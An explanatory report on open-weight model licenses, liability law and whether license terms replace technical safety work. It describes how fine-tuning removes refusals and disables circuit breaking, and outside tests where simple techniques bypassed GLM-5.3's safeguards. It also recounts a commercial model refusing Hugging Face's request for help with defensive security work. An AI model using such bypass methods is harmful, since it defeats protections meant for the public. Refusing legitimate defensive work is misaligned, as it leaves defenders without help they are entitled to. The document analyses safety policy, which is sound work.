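The dispute ended in about a day, according to besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi*. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5 and said that Cursor complied with the license through agreements with partners such as the hosting company Fireworks. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor.

It isn't clear that Cursor broke the license. If Fireworks had a separate deal with Moonshot, the public terms may not have applied. The clause as quoted requires a label and doesn't mention fees. Its threshold is based on users and revenue, so Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation doesn't prove that the company was above it, although the besthub.dev article treats it as proof.

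Under copyright, a developer also has a better chance of enforcing clauses about credit and payment than bans on misuse. *Jacobsen* was about missing credit, and in *MDY* the Ninth Circuit suggested that a licensee who keeps using a work without paying may infringe the copyright, because payment is central to every commercial license. That would help Amazon if it had to enforce Ergo's hosting clause. Under contract law, payment terms usually survive preemption, but Henderson and Lemley think naming rules are more vulnerable to it than bans on harmful uses, because naming rules directly concern copies and derivative models.

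Moonshot didn't have to test any of this in court. Cursor had a public product and a reputation to protect, so a few posts were enough to make it acknowledge Kimi. The stranger in the fraud example has neither, so public criticism would be unlikely to affect them.

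## Whether the terms shift liability to users

A developer that is unlikely to win a lawsuit against a user may still want its license to protect it when others sue it. It can use the license to disclaim warranties, which means it doesn't promise that the model works or suits any purpose. It can also limit damages, which reduces what it owes the user if something goes wrong. Finally, it can require an indemnity, which makes the user cover the developer's losses when a third party sues the developer.

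### What each license contains

| License | Disclaims warranties | Limits damages owed to the user | Requires an indemnity | Prohibits uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, including direct losses | Only from redistributors who offer a warranty or similar commitments | No |
| Llama | Yes | Lost profits and indirect or punitive damages only | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | Yes | Yes, including direct losses | No | Yes |
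| Ergo | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

The disclaimer and the damage limit are ordinary software terms. Canon, for example, reprints Apache's damage limit in an office copier manual. Google's old Gemma terms used nearly the same wording as Apache 2.0, so Google gave up very little protection against claims by its users when it moved Gemma 4 to that license.

Meta's limit on damages is narrower than Apache's. Meta excludes lost profits and indirect damages in the Llama 3.2 license but doesn't mention direct ones. If a faulty model wiped a company's database, the cost of restoring it might count as a direct loss, while sales lost that week would not. To recover that cost, the company would still have to overcome the warranty disclaimer.

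KIberblick and KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* both describe Ergo's license in some detail, and neither mentions any of the three protections. Amazon's lawyers probably included the first two.

A list of prohibited uses does none of these three things. It gives the developer a reason to end the license, and it could help the developer if a user sued over a banned use. For example, an electric company that ran a city's grid on Llama 4 despite Meta's ban would have trouble blaming Meta for a blackout. But the Apache license's disclaimers would probably defeat most such claims without a list.

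### People who never agreed to the license

Suppose a criminal uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to delay an operation, and a patient suffers a permanent injury. The patient never accepted the model's license.

The license can't take away the patient's right to sue, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it. American courts have allowed similar claims against manufacturers for more than a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a man sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

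An indemnity doesn't reduce the patient's claim either. If the patient won $2 million from the developer, the developer would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the criminal.

### A negligence claim against the developer

To win in an American court, the patient would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse matters at nearly every step.

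**Duty.** Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection between the makers and the criminals was too remote. By contrast, in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a driver's death because its contest had encouraged listeners to race. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to get there forced the driver off the road.

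A prohibited-use list could help the developer. A developer that bans attacks on computers does roughly the opposite of what the station did, and its position looks more like that of the gun makers.

**Foreseeable misuse.** The same list of banned uses could help the patient, because a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a use its own policy bans. Meta's policy for Llama 4 has long lists of crimes, and Amazon's policy for Ergo bans attacks on other people's systems.

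A list of banned uses probably does little extra harm to a developer's defense, because a developer without one could hardly claim that misuse was a surprise. It is well known that criminals can misuse a model that writes code, and developers discuss the risk in their own safety reports. In federal court, a victim generally can't use a ban that the developer added after the injury to prove negligence, but can cite one that was already in place.

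**Reasonable care.** In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for this question. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose $1 million of testing and safeguards would cut the chance of a $200 million hospital attack from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so the developer should do the work. Now suppose a lawyer could write a prohibited-use list for $10,000, and the list would cut the chance from 2% to 1.99%. The expected saving is $20,000, so the list is worth writing too. But it leaves almost all of the risk in place, and a developer that did nothing else would still have been careless.

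A list of prohibited uses can be more useful as a warning to honest users than to criminals, who already know that hacking, for example, is dangerous. If a hospital used a model for diagnosis after the developer had told it not to, the developer could argue that it had given the hospital the information it needed. But the warning has to reach the hospital, and application developers often don't pass on a model's terms.

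To prove causation, the patient would have to show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, without this model. The developer could answer that the criminal would have used a different one. That answer is strong while similar models are free to download, and it doesn't depend on the license.

The developer could also argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of cause and effect. Courts tend to reject that argument if the crime was the very risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. A ban on hacking in the license would help the patient's case, because it shows the developer had identified the risk.

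A prohibited-use list helps a developer most when an honest user makes a mistake. When the user is a criminal, the list helps the developer's case on duty but hurts it on foreseeability, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Most claims over criminal misuse would probably fail on duty or causation with or without a list.

Victims of a phishing scam would find it even harder to sue for negligence than the patient would, because courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles.

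### What an indemnity is worth

An indemnity is worth no more than the developer can collect. Suppose a fraudster has cost victims $300,000, the developer has a 10% chance of finding the fraudster, and the fraudster has $20,000 in the bank. The indemnity is then worth about $2,000 before legal fees. Insurance is unlikely to make up the difference, because it generally doesn't cover deliberate crimes. The fraudster may also have obtained the model from someone else and never agreed to indemnify anyone.

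Meta's indemnity covers distribution as well as use, so Meta could try to recover from a hobbyist who published a version of Llama with its refusals removed. But California law governs the license, and courts there generally don't read a broadly worded indemnity as covering the developer's own active negligence. If a victim won by proving that Meta had released Llama carelessly, Meta might have to pay the damages for that carelessness itself.

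Termination could also weaken the indemnity. The Llama 3.2 license's list of sections that remain in force after the agreement ends includes the warranty disclaimer and the damage limit but not the section with the indemnity. Meta could probably still recover for claims that arose before termination, but for later claims, a user could argue that the indemnity ended with the license.

Private individuals may have their own defenses. *Amazon Conditions of Use*, an unsigned ConductAtlas analysis, suggests that US courts could refuse to enforce a broad indemnity against consumers because it is grossly unfair, and that European courts could refuse under the rules on unfair contract terms. The analysis covers Amazon's shopping terms, but its argument would also apply to a student who downloaded Llama.

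Indemnities work much better for hosted services. Amazon's cloud customers agree to indemnify the company against third-party claims over their use of its services, including any activity under their accounts, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas. Amazon knows who those customers are and bills them regularly.

KBY Technologies reports that Amazon also indemnifies customers for Ergo's outputs when they use the model through Bedrock. Such indemnities usually cover copyright claims, so they wouldn't help with a hospital attack. Customers who run the weights themselves use Ergo under the open-weights license instead, and Amazon tells them they are responsible for testing the model and adding suitable guardrails.

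An indemnity is most useful against a solvent company that downloaded the model openly, perhaps for a harmless purpose. Llama's indemnity could make a small startup pay Meta's legal fees in a meritless lawsuit, while a criminal who did real damage would pay nothing.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Amazon released Ergo eight days before that date, and lawyers may disagree about whether a copy downloaded in 2027 counts as placed on the market before then.

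Under the directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. Apache's damage limit and equivalent terms in other licenses would not block the patient's claim, even if the patient had clicked "I accept".

A warning doesn't settle who is liable either. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse, and a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing what might go wrong. A developer that banned medical use could cite the ban as part of how it presented the model, but its case would be weaker if it knew clinics were using the model anyway.

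The directive has limits that matter for AI misuse:

- It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the victims of a phishing scam could not use it.
- Only individuals can claim compensation. The patient could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of repairing its computers.
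- A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer itself. If a company sold a version of Ergo without refusals, Amazon could argue that the defect came from the modification.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would probably qualify. Google and OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that they do, because they give away models while selling related services. Offering the models as free downloads under Apache 2.0 supports their argument somewhat.

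Use restrictions could weaken the claim to this exemption. The directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, and a license with a long list of banned uses may not fit that description. The directive also treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Meta's download form for Llama 4, which asks for users' names and dates of birth, could therefore make it harder to call the release noncommercial.

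Victims can still sue under national negligence law, which the directive doesn't replace. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for open-source models, which covers documentation rather than compensation. Providers of general-purpose AI models normally have to prepare one set of technical documentation for regulators and another for businesses that build on the model. Both sets must describe the model's acceptable-use policies, intended tasks, license and design.

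A provider can skip both sets if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with 55 billion active parameters, like Ergo, would therefore reach the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large model.

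In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which license terms are compatible with the exemption.

| Term | Effect on the exemption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use for research or noncommercial purposes only | Lost | The original LLaMA |
| Ban on redistribution | Lost | The original LLaMA |
| Restriction above a certain number of users | Lost | Llama 4's 700-million-user clause |
| Separate license for certain commercial uses | Lost | Ergo's hosting clause |
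| Credit to the developer | Kept | Notices under Apache 2.0 |
| Narrow, proportionate safety restriction | Can be kept | A ban on building biological weapons |

The examples apply the guidelines and are not rulings by the Commission. Llama 4 and Ergo would lose the exemption because of their commercial clauses, regardless of what their acceptable-use policies prohibited.

Safety restrictions must address serious risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights, and use objective, nondiscriminatory criteria. A ban on weapons of mass destruction should meet this standard. The old Gemma ban on content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people" looks much too vague. Llama 4's military ban falls in between, and Meta's exceptions for selected armed forces would make it harder to call the rule nondiscriminatory.

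A restrictive license can increase a developer's legal burden, because losing the exemption brings more duties. Google avoids this problem with Gemma 4, whose Apache 2.0 license meets the licensing part of the test and contains no acceptable-use policy for Google to describe.

A few terms can move duties to someone else, because EU rules give them that effect. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. Llama 4's EU restriction probably isn't clear enough to do this, since Meta allows other companies to sell products containing the model to European customers.

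Amazon's statement that it did not design Ergo for high-risk uses may work in a similar way. Under the AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally give that company information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The rule covers complete AI systems, and Ergo is only a model, so Amazon couldn't be certain that the exception would protect it. Even so, that possible protection is a better reason for making the statement than the hope of stopping employers from using AI to rank job applicants.

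These rules allocate duties to regulators and business customers. They don't prevent an injured person from suing Amazon.

### Open models and the White House's testing program

The United States has taken a lighter approach. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary program in which the government tests advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. Officials described the details to AI companies at a White House meeting on August 4. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the program would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, leaving open-weight models exempt. Chinese open models would also be exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

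Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that the government should support open models and keep its framework flexible, because fixed rules would soon be outdated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory testing of both open and closed models. On safety grounds, Amodei has the better argument, because developers can't recall open weights after release.

The position began to shift within days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing Wired, reported on August 13 that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier of AI ability. What happened next is unclear. Hess noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was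 still refusing to release information about it.

The exemption applied to open weights regardless of their license, so adding prohibited uses didn't help a developer qualify. The exemption didn't protect anyone from lawsuits, but it could affect liability indirectly. A developer that had passed a government test could use the result as evidence of care, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns came up later. An exempt developer could say in its defense that the government had never asked to see its model.

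### Moving blame or assigning responsibility

Critics argue that the terms mainly let developers shift blame to users, and Henderson and Lemley's concern about false reassurance supports this view. A developer can respond to a scandal by pointing to its policy, as Meta did with ChatBIT, without paying anyone or changing anything. The user who broke the terms may be impossible to find, and the victim still has no compensation.

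The other view is that the party in control of a deployment should be responsible for it. Amazon wrote in its launch post that customers said open weights "put them in control of their AI". A bank that runs Ergo on its own servers chooses the task, the data, the filters and the staff who check the results, and Amazon sees none of these. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a badly designed loan system, that is usually the bank.

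This second view is right about the bank, which can test its system, buy insurance and pay compensation. It is much less convincing for a criminal who uses the model at home. The criminal controls how the model is used but will not take precautions. The developer may have been the only party that could have reduced the risk before release, and a license term making the user responsible doesn't change who could have prevented the harm.

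Even a responsible company needs information from the developer. A small hospital can check whether Ergo ranks its own patients sensibly, but it can't find out what Amazon left out of the training data or afford to repeat the kind of fine-tuning tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If a developer wants its customers to take over responsibility for a model, it should give them its test results along with the weights.

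## Whether the terms replace technical safety work

A developer whose license makes users responsible for misuse may feel less need to spend money on making the model itself safe. In that case, license terms and technical work would be what economists call substitutes. But a company that has thought carefully about which uses to ban may also be more likely to test its models, which would make the two complements.

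License terms may substitute for technical safety work, so that a developer with more of one needs less of the other, or complement it, so that each is more useful with the other. If they are substitutes, developers with strict terms should do less filtering, safety training and testing than developers with permissive licenses, and a developer that drops its terms should do more. If they are complements, the two should increase and decrease together, but this could also happen because large companies can afford more of both.

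### Six releases compared

In the table, "unclear" means that neither the developer's announcement nor press coverage settles the point.

| Release | Prohibited-use list | Data filtering | Safety post-training | Worst-case fine-tuning test | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | Few violations, no rates; "low" weapons knowledge |
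| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes, for child safety | Yes | None reported | One conclusion on cyberattacks, no scores |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | No, only a duty to obey the law | Yes, for weapons | Yes | Yes | Detailed scores |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | No | Yes | Yes | None reported | Few violations, no rates |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with extra training for open weights | Unclear | Release thresholds met, details left to the model card |
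| Ergo (December 2026) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None among the launch benchmarks |

OpenAI published by far the most technical safety work, and its usage policy for gpt-oss is the least restrictive in the table. Meta wrote a long list of restrictions for Llama 4 but published only one conclusion from its dangerous-capability tests. These two releases fit the idea that terms replace technical safety work.

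Google reported less testing after it dropped its list of prohibited uses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the terms replaced technical safety work. This change within one company is better evidence than a difference between OpenAI and Meta, which differ in many other ways. Every developer whose practice is known did both filtering and safety training, with or without a list. The terms don't seem to have changed the amount of technical work much.

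This reading is tentative because it rests on six releases from four companies, and the pattern nearly disappears without OpenAI. The models range from a version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, and their release dates span more than 20 months. Developers have more reason to test larger and newer models, whatever the license.

No developer publishes what it spends on safety for each model, so the table can compare only what companies disclosed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A "yes" in the filtering column could therefore mean thorough filtering or very little.

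China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Several of these companies, including Alibaba and Z.AI, have released models under permissive licenses. If developers made up for missing restrictions with technical work, one would expect more published results. But the count also includes hosted models, and the companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

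### Policies as a target for refusal training

The best evidence that policies and technical work support each other comes from how developers train models to refuse. Klyman points out that Meta's report on Llama 2 lists the risks its training was meant to reduce, including terrorism, defamation and unqualified medical advice, and that this list closely matches the model's acceptable-use policy. OpenAI removed some erotic text from GPT-4's training data because it violated the company's usage policies. Anthropic counted a refusal by Claude 3 as a mistake if the request didn't violate the company's policy.

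A written policy gives the people who train the model a standard to follow. Without one, two contractors rating the same answer might disagree about whether the model should have refused.

But a company can write such a list without putting it in a license. Klyman calls the rules for the model itself a "model behavior policy". These rules often differ from the rules for users. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't prohibit users from generating rude text.

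Developers need to decide what a model should refuse, but they can do that and still release it under Apache 2.0. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse hateful content that its usage policy doesn't mention, and Google kept a list of content for Gemma 4 to avoid after it stopped imposing such a list on users.

### Harms that depend on context

License terms are more useful when a model can't recognize a harmful use from the prompt. Suppose an employer asks a model to rank 200 job applicants by experience. The prompt looks the same whether a manager will read all the applications or a program will automatically reject the bottom 150. A developer could train the model to refuse every such request, but that would block a lot of harmless work. A license can instead require the employer to have a person check the decisions, as Amazon's license for Ergo does.

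Some use restrictions depend on information the model doesn't have. Klyman found in 2024 that the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all restricted surveillance to some extent. Google prohibited tracking people without their consent, but a list of phone locations given to a model doesn't show whether the owners agreed. The developer AI21 Labs prohibited customers from automatically posting generated text where more than 100 people might see it, but the model has no information about how large the audience will be.

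Missing context can also make a model refuse people it should help. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, while defending itself against an attacker in July 2026, turned to Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. A defender's request can look very much like an attacker's. A contract can allow security work and ban attacks even when both involve the same code.

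The developer of an open-weight model can't see the context either, so these terms depend on users applying them honestly. An employer with a legal department may well do so, but a stalker won't. This is still the best argument that terms complement technical work, because they can prevent some harms by mostly law-abiding users that refusal training can't.

### The appeal of a cheap alternative

The argument that use restrictions replace technical safety work starts with developers' incentives. A small developer can copy a standard list of prohibited uses in an afternoon and look responsible to journalists and regulators. A safety test takes skilled staff and computing time, and it can produce an embarrassing result or delay a launch. The list is unlikely to embarrass the developer, because hardly anyone measures whether it works. Klyman warns that companies in a hurry to release models may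 invest little in the teams needed to enforce their policies.

Developers have an incentive to rely on license terms instead of technical safety work, but there is little evidence that they have done so. Good evidence would be an internal record of a company canceling a safety test because its lawyers thought the license covered the risk, but no such record is public.

Better evidence supports Henderson and Lemley's concern that the terms discourage safety testing by outsiders. Klyman cites research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers with acceptable-use policies had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

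The problem is worse for open weights, because a worst-case fine-tuning test starts by removing the model's refusals, a step the Llama 4 and Ergo terms appear to prohibit. Meta and Amazon could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts good-faith safety research, with no obvious downside for them.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

Some technical work takes fewer resources than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons from the training data.

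The filter first flagged every document that contained enough terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. This lowered the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

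The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that is less than $9,000, and a law firm could easily charge more to draft a custom license. Filtering costs grow with the amount of text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, the same method would cost around $240,000, which a company able to pay for the training can afford.

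The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than guessing on one form of a test of hazardous biology. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology papers that the filter had removed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

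Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material after the main training, worked about as well as filtering on unmodified models. But even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, while the filtered models remained ignorant of the harmful material. An honest user, such as a company that trains a model on its own documents, could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

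The method has several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning and a passage together.
- A determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that a few thousand more would cost little. They expect good training data to be the harder thing to get, and note that the dataset and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make.
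- They worked with small models that had no chat training, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts.
- Filtering seems to work for specialist knowledge but not for general behavior. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that it sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

The last limit matters most for a comparison with licenses, because much of what acceptable-use policies prohibit, such as harassment and fraud, takes no specialist knowledge. A model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no developer could filter out all the training data that teaches a model to do that.

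The result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that halving several biology datasets made no noticeable difference to gpt-oss. But half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything relevant. Their models were also much smaller and were trained on far less text.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Before the open release, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

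Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model becoming steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. The company traced the skill to security content in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose.

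| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model couldn't solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved 81%, a high score for a model that anyone can download, and kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

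The effect was probably weaker than in the biology experiment because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Facts about pathogens come from a fairly small set of documents, but a model that understands how the Linux kernel manages memory already knows much of what it needs to attack the kernel. Moonshot wanted to sell a good coding model, so it couldn't remove that knowledge. Moonshot also started from a model that could solve a third of the tasks.

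Moonshot said it only wanted to keep open weights from extending the limits of hacking ability, and it argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Among open models, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so an attacker who wanted the stronger model could download DeepSeek's instead.

Moonshot measured the same model with and without a safeguard and published both numbers. No developer has done this for a list of prohibited uses. Moonshot also released the weights under its own license, which Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists under the model's name, so a custom license and technical work went together in this case. But a custom license doesn't necessarily restrict use. The special condition on the company's earlier Kimi K2.5 concerned credit rather than misuse.

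### What each approach buys

Suppose 1,000 people download a model to break into other people's computers. A ban in the license might deter ten of them, perhaps fewer. Removing data, as Moonshot did, would affect all 1,000, including those who never saw the license, but each would still succeed at about nine-tenths of the tasks they could have done before.

A license ban on attacks is much cheaper than keeping hacking skills out of the model, and it does less harm to legitimate users. A security team can use the model's full ability under a license that prohibits only attacks, but it would have to retrain the model to recover skills the developer left out. Moonshot argued that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that nobody else reviews. A developer deciding whether to leave out hacking skills therefore has to weigh a small reduction in what criminals can do against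 a similar loss for defenders.

The choice is easier for biological weapons because few users need that knowledge, the possible harm is enormous, and filtering seems to remove much more of the ability. A developer that relied on a ban alone would save very little money.

### Outside tests of open models' safeguards

A developer can also do safety training badly, and outside tests suggest that the safeguards on many open-weight models are weak. Government testers in the United States and Britain found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The model was limited more by its ability than by its refusals. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

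In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.AI. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Z.AI released the model in stages, but this evidently didn't guarantee that it would refuse harmful requests.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, so this was not an independent test. The comparison also favors hosted models, since a host can add filters that a downloader can leave out.

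*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) compared models more broadly and reported large differences in how they behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

These tests don't show whether license terms replace technical work, because they mostly compare open models with hosted ones. It would be more useful to give the same harmful requests to the six releases in the first table, retrain each model on the same small budget to stop it from refusing, and then repeat the requests. The first round would show how much safety training each developer had done, and the second would show how much of it survives retraining. A lab could test gpt-oss and Gemma 4 this way without asking permission, but it would be wise to ask Meta and Amazon before testing Llama 4 and Ergo.
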